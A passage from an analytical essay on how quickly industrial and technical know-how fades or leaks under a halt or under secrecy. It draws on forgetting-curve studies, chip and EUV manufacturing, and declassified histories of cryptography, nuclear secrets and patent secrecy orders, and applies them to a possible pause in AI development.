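| Secrecy | Secrecy laws cover designs and some materials | Companies keep their best recipes private, but the basic methods are public | Private recipes could vanish with the companies |
| One customer | A single government | Many companies, states and users | The law blocks demand without removing it |
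| Costly tests | Rare explosions, then none | Large runs are costly, small ones cheap | No large runs |

Secrecy kept knowledge of Fogbank from outsiders who might have preserved it, and it also left fewer people who might have noticed that the purification process had changed. A secret training recipe faces the same danger. If an old recipe worked partly because its web text contained something its makers considered rubbish, a later team with better filters could remove that material, follow every written step and get a worse model. Small trial runs would probably catch most such mistakes, but not all.

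The clearest difference between Fogbank and an AI halt is demand. Fogbank's only customer wanted none for about a decade, so nobody had a reason to keep the plant or question the recipe. During an AI halt, companies and states that expected to resume would have good reason to store code, pay former engineers and keep their skills fresh on permitted work. A halt meant to let know-how fade would have to restrict those preparations as well as the training runs.

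The recovery was also harder because the Navy wanted the specific material that had a record of nuclear tests. An AI developer does not need an exact copy and can use any method that produces the same ability.

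## Production data on how factories forget, and what it implies for AI chips

Fogbank was one troubled restart, so it can't show how fast factories normally lose their skill. Economists have tried to measure this from the output records of ordinary factories, mostly shipyards and aircraft plants. Their results are relevant to AI mainly because AI chips are also made in factories.

### Learning curves and forgetting curves

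In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft workers needed fewer hours for each successive plane. Every time the total number built doubled, the hours per plane fell by about 20 per cent. Economists write this learning curve as

L = A × E^θ,

where L is the labour needed for a plane, A is the labour needed for the first one, and E, for experience, is the number built so far, counting the current plane. The exponent θ is negative, and each doubling of E cuts the hours by 1 − 2^θ. Wright's 20 per cent corresponds to a θ of −0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

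In this formula a plane from thirty years ago adds as much experience as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in 1990. In their version,

E this month = δ × E last month + units built last month,

where δ is the share of experience that the factory keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nothing fades and the formula is Wright's again. If δ is below 1 and production stops, experience shrinks by the same proportion every month.

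Economists can't observe E directly, so they look for the values of δ and θ that best fit the records. These estimates are reliable only if output rose and fell a lot. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the example of a factory with steady output, whose records might fit a learning rate of 20 per cent with no forgetting just as well as a rate of 25 per cent with 5 per cent forgetting. So much of the research concerns wartime shipyards and one airliner because their output varied enough to separate the two effects.

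"Forgetting" here means that an organisation loses experience. A factory that dismisses its welders and later hires new ones has lost experience, even though no welder has forgotten anything.

### Liberty ships

In 1941 the United States began an emergency programme to build merchant ships, and its yards built 2,580 of a single type, the Liberty ship. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) surveys the many studies of these yards. An early study found that the labour needed per ship fell by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944.

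Argote, Beckman and Epple compared output with labour, equipment and experience at 13 of the yards. They estimated that a yard lost 15 to 25 per cent of its experience every month. At 25 per cent a month, only 3.2 per cent would remain after a year. That is hard to believe, since a yard that closed for a year would still have its cranes and drawings, and could probably rehire many of its old workers.

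Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original records in the US National Archives and concluded that the true rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". The better records let him allow for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switches to a larger or more complicated ship, it needs more labour per vessel, and anyone who counts all ships alike will mistake the extra labour for forgetting. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the physicist César Hidalgo's work, quotes him as putting Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 per cent a month. Both can be right if the data are too noisy to rule out zero.

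In earlier work on one Californian yard, Thompson also questioned how much the shipbuilders had learned. According to Bongers, he attributed much of the rise in output per worker to extra equipment and lower quality. A yard would not lose these gains by forgetting, since new cranes raise output for as long as they work, and welding faster by being careless is not a skill.

### The Lockheed L-1011

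The L-1011 TriStar was a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built in California between 1970 and 1984. It competed with the very similar DC-10 in a decade of oil shocks and recession, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. The company lost several billion dollars on the programme. It recorded the labour that went into each of the 250 planes, and Benkard used the records for 238 of them.

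At first the hours per plane followed an ordinary learning curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then orders collapsed and the hours per plane began to rise. They kept rising after production picked up, and reached a second peak with plane 181 in March 1980. Wright's formula can't produce such a rise, because in it hours fall as cumulative output grows, and cumulative output never falls.

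When Benkard let experience fade in his model, the unexplained variation in the data dropped by more than three-quarters. He estimated that Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience each month, or 61 per cent over a year. He also found that only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over from the standard L-1011 to a shorter version that Lockheed introduced in 1978, although the same plants made both. The first shorter plane therefore took about 25 per cent more labour than a standard one would have.

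A clause in Lockheed's union contract probably made the forgetting worse. When the company cut jobs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace others. When jobs opened, workers moved up in a similar chain. One vacancy could move as many as ten people, each of whom then had to learn a new task.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later offered a simpler explanation, summarised in *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011): parts shortages and strikes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10 and the smaller MD-80. They knew that parts ran short when orders recovered, and that airlines with grounded aircraft demanded components from unfinished planes. When the three economists added shortages and strikes to their model, it tracked the MD-80's costs closely without organisational forgetting.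 In the L-1011 data, it also left much less for forgetting to explain.

They checked this against strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. But a strike is a mild test of forgetting, because supervisors kept the line going and the workers came back within months. They also had no figures on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure. Their criticism is good reason to treat Benkard's 4 per cent a month as an upper estimate for Lockheed, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had closed the line and dispersed everyone.

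Organizations seem to lose more know-how when staff leave than when the remaining staff go without practice. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, a study of ambulance companies, separated the two effects and found that staff turnover had twice the effect of lack of practice.

### What the rates imply for an idle factory

Suppose a factory runs steadily for years and then stops. After T idle months, it has a fraction δ^T of its experience left. The last column below uses the same formula to show how long the factory takes to get back to 90 per cent of its old level of experience if it resumes at its old rate of output after five idle years.

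| Experience lost each month | Left after 12 months | Left after 60 months | Months to regain 90% after 60 idle months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (highest Liberty ship estimate) | 3.2% | 0.000003% | 8 |
| 6% (upper figure attributed to Thompson) | 48% | 2.4% | 37 |
| 4% (Benkard's L-1011) | 61% | 8.6% | 54 |
| 3% (lower figure attributed to Thompson) | 69% | 16% | 70 |
| 0% (also consistent with Thompson) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

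With Benkard's θ of −0.63, a year without production would raise the labour needed for a plane by about 36 per cent, and five years would multiply it by 4.7. By then, Lockheed would have lost most of the productivity it had gained since the first plane.

Less intuitively, the last column shows that among the factories that forget at all, the one that forgets fastest recovers soonest, because almost all its know-how at any time comes from the past few months and it can replace that in a few months more. The formula also implies that the rebuild time R grows quickly at the start of a halt and then levels off at the time it takes to learn the work from scratch. At Benkard's rate, a factory idle for a century needs 56 months to regain 90 per cent of its old level, only two months more than one idle for five years.

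That result depends on the factory reaching its old output at once, with equipment, suppliers and staff in place. A real restart would be slower. None of these studies covered a five-year gap, so the 60-month figures extend a short-run pattern well past the data. The curves also measure only how many hours a product takes to make, so they can't represent a case in which the product doesn't work at all.

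### Two restarts

NASA never tried to build a new F-1 rocket engine, although the F-1 is the standard example of a machine that nobody could rebuild from its drawings. Sixty-five of these engines flew between 1967 and 1973. About forty years later, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took old ones apart to see whether a modern version might suit a new rocket. They concentrated on the gas generator, a small combustion chamber that drives the engine's fuel pump, because its parts were small enough to test in Marshall's laboratories, according to SpaceNews. They made new computer drawings from 3D scans of the parts.

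In January 2013 they fired a gas generator several times. It used components from museums and displays, according to *Blast from the Past* (2013). NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* adds that a group of young engineers had refurbished the generator, and that modern instruments recorded data nobody had collected in the 1960s.

The surviving drawings left out the quirks of each hand-built engine and weren't in a form that modern design software could use. The engineers solved both problems in months by measuring real engines. But they refurbished old hardware, and NASA chose a different design for its rocket before anyone built a complete new F-1. The case shows that a few surviving specimens can make up for incomplete drawings. It doesn't show how long rebuilding the whole engine would have taken, since that would have needed new tooling, new suppliers and welders able to do very difficult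 work.

Polaroid film is a better test because customers bought the revived product. Polaroid announced in February 2008 that it would stop making instant film. Florian Kaps, an Austrian enthusiast, and André Bosman, who had managed production at Polaroid's factory in the Dutch town of Enschede, bought the machinery there for about $3 million and hired around ten former employees. They called their company the Impossible Project.

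The team had the machines and people who had run them for decades, but they couldn't get the ingredients. Instant film develops itself using many thin layers of dyes and chemicals, and several of those came from plants that had closed. The team had to invent a new film using materials that were still on sale. Their first black-and-white film came out in March 2010. Polaroid's film had contained a dye that shielded the picture from daylight as it left the camera. The new film had no adequate replacement, so photographers had to cover each picture immediately. Some images also deteriorated within months. The company spent most of the next decade improving the film, but its colour pictures still took several times as long to develop as Polaroid's had.

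The work took so long because Polaroid's suppliers stopped production when its orders ended, and each plant that closed had made something the people in Enschede had never known how to make. Neither the learning curve nor tacit knowledge explains this delay.

### Why chips resemble these cases

A factory makes chips by coating a disc of silicon with light-sensitive material, projecting a pattern onto it, etching the pattern into the surface and repeating this for each layer. An advanced chip needs more than a thousand steps over about three months, and almost every step has to work. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips will be good. At 99.9 per cent the share falls to 37 per cent, and at 99 per cent fewer than one in 20,000 chips works. Real defects don't follow this model exactly, since many come from stray particles and circuits can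 include spare parts. But the arithmetic shows why a modest loss of skill could stop chip production altogether, while an aircraft factory that has lost skill still delivers planes, at a higher cost.

Only three companies make the most advanced chips in volume: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes most of the chips that train AI models. More than twenty companies were at the leading edge in the early 2000s, but the others dropped out as costs rose. The remaining three all depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the finest patterns. Inside each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet gives off a flash of light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, and only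 the German firm Zeiss makes mirrors smooth enough. ASML buys from thousands of suppliers, many of them the only source of their part. If it closed for a long time, it would face Polaroid's supply problem with many more parts.

It is less clear whether chip factories forget as quickly as aircraft factories. According to Benkard, the industries with documented forgetting have labour-intensive work and high staff turnover, and individual workers do most of the learning. Chip production is highly automated, and he notes that learning there comes mainly from engineers who fine-tune the process. Much of that learning ends up in machine settings and software, which remain when staff leave. A study by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson supports this. When the car plant they studied added a second shift, the new workers were soon making as few mistakes as the first shift, so the plant's systems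 must have held much of its know-how.

But settings are useful only while the machines, the materials and the building stay the same. Under a policy called "Copy Exactly", Intel builds new factories by copying every detail of a successful one, including details with no known effect on the chips, in case they matter. Like Fogbank's makers, Intel's engineers know that their process works without knowing every reason why. After a long gap, nobody could copy a factory exactly because some of the original materials would be gone.

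Skilled staff matter most when a factory is starting up or something has gone wrong. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. In 2023 it postponed full production to 2025, and its chairman blamed a shortage of workers experienced in installing the equipment. The company flew in technicians from Taiwan and sent American recruits there for a year or more of training. The factory began volume production in late 2024, and its yield, the share of chips that work, soon matched that of similar factories in Taiwan. TSMC took between three and four years to start making chips in Arizona that it already made in Taiwan, even though ASML and all its other suppliers were still in business.

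Other estimates depend on what has to be replaced. The Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that it would take at least three years and $350 billion to replace the capacity of Taiwan's contract chipmakers if the world permanently lost them. This estimate also assumes that the equipment makers survive. Only ASML has completed the development of EUV machines. It had a working prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV reached the market in about 2019.

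### China's attempt to copy EUV

China's effort to build an EUV machine is close to an experiment on this question. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it let the licence lapse the next year. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so China has had to develop its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, about six years into a government programme that the technology company Huawei helps to coordinate. The machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years".

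The team included former ASML engineers, and Reuters's sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The recruiters looked especially for recently retired Chinese-born engineers, offered large signing bonuses and gave some of the engineers false identities to use inside the laboratory. The team also bought parts of older ASML machines on the second-hand market. About a hundred recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk.

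*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* describes a precedent for the recruiters' reasoning. In the late eighteenth century, an American textile business acquired a copy of an English spinning machine, but nobody there could make it work until Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in England, arrived and repaired it. British law at the time forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate.

If the project meets even the later date, China will have gone from a prototype to working chips in about five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. Making working chips on a prototype is easier than reaching commercial production, as ASML did, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's speed. The account relies on anonymous sources, and a machine that produces the light may still be far from printing a usable pattern. The optics were the weakest part, because Chinese institutes couldn't match Zeiss's mirrors.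 Still, the case suggests that R for EUV is around ten years for a large state that spends heavily, has old machines to study and can hire people who built them.

A group that restarted production after a long halt might have the old machines but not the experienced engineers. The retired engineers recruited in Shenzhen apparently teach others now, which suggests that an engineer who is 45 when production stops could still do so twenty years later. After forty years, very few could. A restart would then be more like ASML's first development than like China's copy, though its engineers would know which of the competing approaches had worked.

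### Leading-edge chips, all chips, and the chips that already exist

A halt on AI would not by itself stop advanced chip manufacture. TSMC makes phone and laptop processors using the same machines and much the same process as for AI chips, so its engineers would keep practising as long as people bought phones and laptops. The skills most at risk would be those that AI chips use most heavily, such as stacking fast memory and packaging it beside the processor. Demand for AI chips now funds much of the industry's expansion, and without it companies would probably build fewer factories and take longer over each new generation. That would slow progress, but engineers would still know how to make the existing chips. For the most advanced manufacturing skills to be lost, governments would have to restrict advanced chips for every purpose, over the objections of their users.

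Losing the leading edge would also leave most of the chip industry intact. Dozens of companies make less advanced chips for cars, appliances and power supplies with an older kind of lithography machine, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell. These machines can make more advanced chips too, by projecting a pattern in several passes. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 this way, and developers trained many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023 on that chip. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used the same method to make processors of a similar generation since about 2022.

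So if everyone forgot how to make EUV machines, AI developers could fall back roughly to the hardware of 2020. The training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier would take about seven weeks on ten thousand A100s, instead of under three weeks on newer chips, assuming that each A100 sustained 1.5 × 10^14 operations a second. It would use more electricity and cost more, but a large company could afford it. Losing all chipmaking would set computing back to before the 1960s, but that would take a general collapse of industry, since so many products need chips and so many factories in so many countries make them.

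The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia model that followed the A100. These chips will eventually fail. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent would be lost each year, and 15 per cent of the stock would remain after twenty years. That would still equal over two million H100s, more than two hundred times as many as the example run needs.

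The true rate of loss could be lower, because engineers can clear many faults by restarting the machine, and chips in storage wear more slowly than chips in use. It could also be higher, because ageing electronics fail more often and spare parts run out. In either case, a large training run would remain possible for decades after people forgot how to make new chips, unless a treaty also controlled the old ones.

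## Declassified records of secret and suppressed technologies

Even a treaty that controlled the old chips would leave AI know-how in papers, code and people's heads, so a government enforcing a halt might try to restrict the knowledge as well. States have restricted knowledge of other technologies, sometimes for decades. Declassified files occasionally give both when insiders made a discovery and when outsiders made it independently. The lag shows how long secrecy kept the knowledge from everyone else.

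### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Armies had to distribute enormous numbers of keys, and in the 1960s James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interested in this problem. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure messages needed a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from 1944. The report suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract it, since he knew what he had added. Nobody had put the idea into practice, but a copy of the report had survived for about 25 years, and a single reader, Ellis, was able to revive the idea from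 it.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that a similar trick was possible in principle with coded messages. His number theory was weak, so he left the search for a practical method to colleagues. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson then found others, one of which is simple enough to try with small numbers.

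Suppose everybody knows a base, 2, and a modulus, 11, meaning that Anne and Ben keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. Anne secretly chooses 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Ben secretly chooses 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ = 16, which is 5. Anne raises Ben's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves 4. Ben raises Anne's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent, and can use it as a key. An eavesdropper could work backwards from 8 and 5 by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long this was far beyond any computer of the time.

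Outsiders soon had the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, suggested in June 1976 that public-key cryptography was possible, and that November they published the same key exchange Williamson had found. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had proposed a weaker scheme in 1974. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that the two groups made the discovery in parallel.

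GCHQ disclosed its part only in December 1997. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that Ellis had died a few days earlier. According to The Aperiodical, the agency published his original 1970 papers alongside a speech its director gave at MIT in 2016.

The dates also allow a rough comparison of closed and open research. GCHQ took three years and ten months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's practical method, while the academics went from Diffie and Hellman's suggestion to RSA in ten months. The academics also invented a family of schemes that GCHQ had not thought of, though these turned out to be weak. One pair of cases proves little, but many more people could work on a published problem than on a secret one.

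### Differential cryptanalysis

Secrecy lasted longer for a code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. Around 1974 IBM designed a cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. DES contains eight fixed tables that scramble the data. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had advised IBM, and many people suspected the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

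*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers, explains why the IBM team kept its reasons for choosing the tables secret. The team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. Explaining the tables would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers. After talks with the NSA, the team kept quiet to preserve the American lead in cryptography.

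The attack uses pairs of messages. DES combines data with the key by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the machine combines messages a and b with the same key k, the key cancels out of the difference between the results:

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b.

An analyst who chooses two messages with a known difference can predict how that difference will probably change in each of the cipher's 16 rounds, without knowing the key. When the final output fits the prediction, the analyst can deduce part of the key.

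Bert den Boer published some of these ideas in 1988, in an attack on a Japanese cipher. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In July of that year, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir 1990) showed that it could break a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. But according to Coppersmith, breaking the full cipher would take about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing, or more than a thousand terabytes, all encrypted by the target's own machine.

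| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lag | Insiders' disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| Key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | December 1997 |
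| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

The number of people looking probably explains part of the difference. If each outside group has a 1 per cent chance of making a discovery in any year, five groups would take about 20 years on average and a hundred groups about one. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, but by the late 1980s the subject had regular conferences and hundreds of researchers. Yet the small community of the 1970s found public-key cryptography within a few years, so how hard a discovery is and how badly people want it must matter too.

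Outsiders worked out several of DES's design rules by studying its substitution tables. The cipher was also unusually resistant to differential cryptanalysis, an attack published later, which suggested that its designers had already known about it. AI developers who release a model but keep the training recipe private face a similar problem, because users can infer some of the recipe from what the model does.

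### Nuclear secrets

In August 1945, almost as soon as it had used the atomic bomb, the US government decided what to reveal about it and published the Smyth Report, an official account of the wartime project. Dennis observes that the report contains much about the uranium bomb and little about the plutonium one.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain, a wartime partner. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working from library books. This would be the obvious legal model for a government that wanted to keep new AI methods secret no matter who discovered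 them.

The main test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had spent several months piecing together the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified publications, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate. The government learned of his article before *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, could print it, and in March a federal judge blocked publication.

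To persuade the judge that Morland's article was dangerous, officials had to suggest that it was largely right, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. A researcher for the defence found relevant reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

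American scientists worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1951, so secrecy kept it from the general public for 28 years. Secrecy worked much less well against states with weapons laboratories. Soviet physicists reached the principle in 1954, and Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, though spies or the analysis of fallout may have given some of them hints. The public took so long mainly because few private citizens had a reason to try. Morland had little training in physics but worked out most of the principle in months.

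In 1964 managers at the Livermore laboratory began an experiment to find out how easily another country, the "Nth" to do so, could design a nuclear bomb from published information. They hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons. Three took part in all, and two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, completed the work. They could use only unclassified publications, with some computing and technical support. When they wanted to carry out a test, they described it in writing, and weapons experts told them the probable result.

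The Nth Country Experiment ended in April 1967, after about two and a half years and three person-years of work. Livermore's experts apparently judged the design credible, though the declassified summary is heavily redacted. In 1943 the same task occupied many of the world's best physicists. Unlike those physicists, Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published nuclear science.

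But they never had to obtain nuclear material, make any parts or assemble anything. The experts' answers also replaced real tests, so the pair could not misread their own results. The experiment therefore measured how quickly able people can rebuild a design from explicit knowledge, but not the workshop skills and judgement that weapons designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi. In an equivalent test for AI, two graduates would specify a large training run on paper, and experienced engineers would tell them how each trial would have turned out.

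In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. He found that many had built working machines with small teams and little or no foreign help, even though they had to make the equipment too. He concluded that controls on technology can't hold back a competent state for long, and that preventing proliferation depends more on whether states want nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build centrifuges.

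Countries without a strong industrial base found the task much harder. Libya bought designs and components from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan but had made little progress when it gave up in 2003. Iran had plenty of written information, but many of its early centrifuges broke. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) attributes the breakages to a simple mistake in handling the parts, which Iranian engineers identified by trial and error, probably in some weeks. They found this missing piece of tacit knowledge quickly because each failure was cheap and obvious.

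Carrigan also found that successful nuclear programmes almost always employed their own citizens, after sending some of them abroad to study, often in civilian nuclear laboratories. South Africa sent five of its laboratory heads to train at Argonne in the United States. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for hostile states and paid for projects to keep them at home, but the exodus never happened. As recently as 2003, American officials were still watching for Russian scientists leaving, while Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

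China's EUV project partly fits this pattern, since its recruiters looked for Chinese-born engineers who had worked for ASML. A halt on AI would begin long after this kind of training, because universities in dozens of countries already teach deep learning and their graduates work worldwide.

### Secrecy orders, and the secrets that never came out

An inventor normally gets a patent in exchange for publishing the invention. But under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if it thinks publication would harm national security. It renews the order each year for as long as an agency asks.

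The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures on secrecy orders. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The office imposed 356 new ones in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. Most of the new orders came from the military, including 281 from the Navy and Air Force.

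These figures don't represent 6,471 lost or even fully hidden technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the mildest orders only restrict exports and let companies share the invention for legitimate business. In 2024, 145 of the new orders were of this type. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped fund, so its agencies and contractors can keep using them. But the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing an order, so outsiders can't tell how much technology the orders cover.

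It is also hard to tell how long these secrets last. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had once been under secrecy orders. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and the most common length was one year. But a patent could enter this sample only if the government had lifted its order. If half of all orders last four years and the other half never end, a researcher who sees only the lifted orders will find an average of four years. Between 2020 and 2024 the Patent Office lifted 81 orders, an average of about one in 380 of those in effect each year. At that rate, 97 per cent of orders would still be in effect after a decade.

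The same bias affects the cryptographic cases. Ellis wrote that his profession normally reveals a secret only once there is clearly no further benefit in keeping it. By then outsiders have usually found it, so the secrets we can date are mostly ones that others rediscovered. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he knew of no stronger attack on DES than the one made public, and Coppersmith did not answer. He may have had nothing to hide. But if IBM or the NSA did know of a stronger attack that nobody else has found, its lag would now be more than fifty years, and no list of declassified secrets would include it. The lags of three to sixteen years are therefore likely to be shorter than is typical of state secrets.

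Secret US patent applications from the Second World War are a less biased sample, because the government opened most of them at the same time, whether or not anyone had rediscovered their contents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on subjects including radar and synthetic materials. The orders covered roughly one in 25 applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. In November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

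To look for leaks, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He counted how often each stem appeared in the text of other patents and in books. Until 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than the others. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. So the orders seem to have kept thousands of inventions out of print for up to five years. But the test would miss an outsider who made the same invention but named it differently, and wartime censorship was also in force.

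Secrecy also held back people who would have built on the hidden work. Gross found that patents kept secret for longer were less likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years later, but the difference faded among patents filed after that. He concludes that the delay prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the original inventions were not permanently forgotten.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar result for peacetime. Because nobody could cite a secret patent, they compared the older patents each one had built on with similar patents outside its line of work. While a secrecy order was in force, about 40 per cent fewer new inventions appeared in the affected line, and the shortfall continued after the order ended. A halt that kept new AI methods out of print could slow the remaining work D in the same way, even if some researchers kept making discoveries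 in private.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is the most famous example of a society that gave up a weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword. On his account, the shoguns concentrated gunmaking in a few towns from 1607, required official permission for every order and gradually bought fewer guns. Samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Perrin presented the case as proof that a country can choose to give up a military technology.

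Later historians found far more guns than his account implies. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how villagers kept guns under licence to scare boar and deer from their crops, and in some domains peasants had more guns than the samurai. Lords kept stocks of guns in their castles, and gunnery schools kept teaching. Armies stopped shooting at each other mainly because they had stopped fighting. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries.

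Gunsmiths kept their skills as well. In about 1819 Kunitomo Ikkansai, from one of the main gunmaking families, built air guns after studying a Dutch one, and he later made reflecting telescopes. But Japan fell behind Europe, where repeated wars had brought funding for better designs. When Western warships became a threat, the domain of Saga worked from a Dutch book and, after repeated failures, began casting modern iron cannon in the early 1850s.

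Tokugawa Japan suppressed guns but never lost the technology. The controls lasted because a single government dominated the country, faced no foreign invasion and allowed people to keep guns for farming and hunting. Allowing these uses also preserved the knowledge, as permission to train small models would during an AI halt. An important difference is that no foreign rival would be improving the technology during a worldwide halt.

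### Withdrawing knowledge that is already public

GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries secret from the start, when only a small group knew them. Governments have had much less success suppressing information after people have read it.

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and published about a hundred papers on it the following year. In 1940 scientists in the United States persuaded journals to hold back further work. This kept some important measurements from other countries, but fission itself was already known. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would attract the same kind of attention.

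The United States made a similar attempt with centrifuges. In 1960 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on them as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described his research in an unclassified American report. The United States then pressed West Germany and the Netherlands to classify centrifuge work. But libraries already had the report, and Carrigan notes that it later helped Iraq's scientists. The new rules did keep later improvements secret to some extent.

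Cryptographers faced pressure at an even earlier stage. In August 1977 a column in *Scientific American* described RSA encryption and offered the full paper to readers who sent a stamped envelope. An NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, had just warned the engineers' professional body that publishing such work might break export law. MIT delayed the mailing for several months while lawyers reviewed the matter, then sent out thousands of copies. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions by private citizens and academics, but lifted both within months, after the inventors complained to the press.

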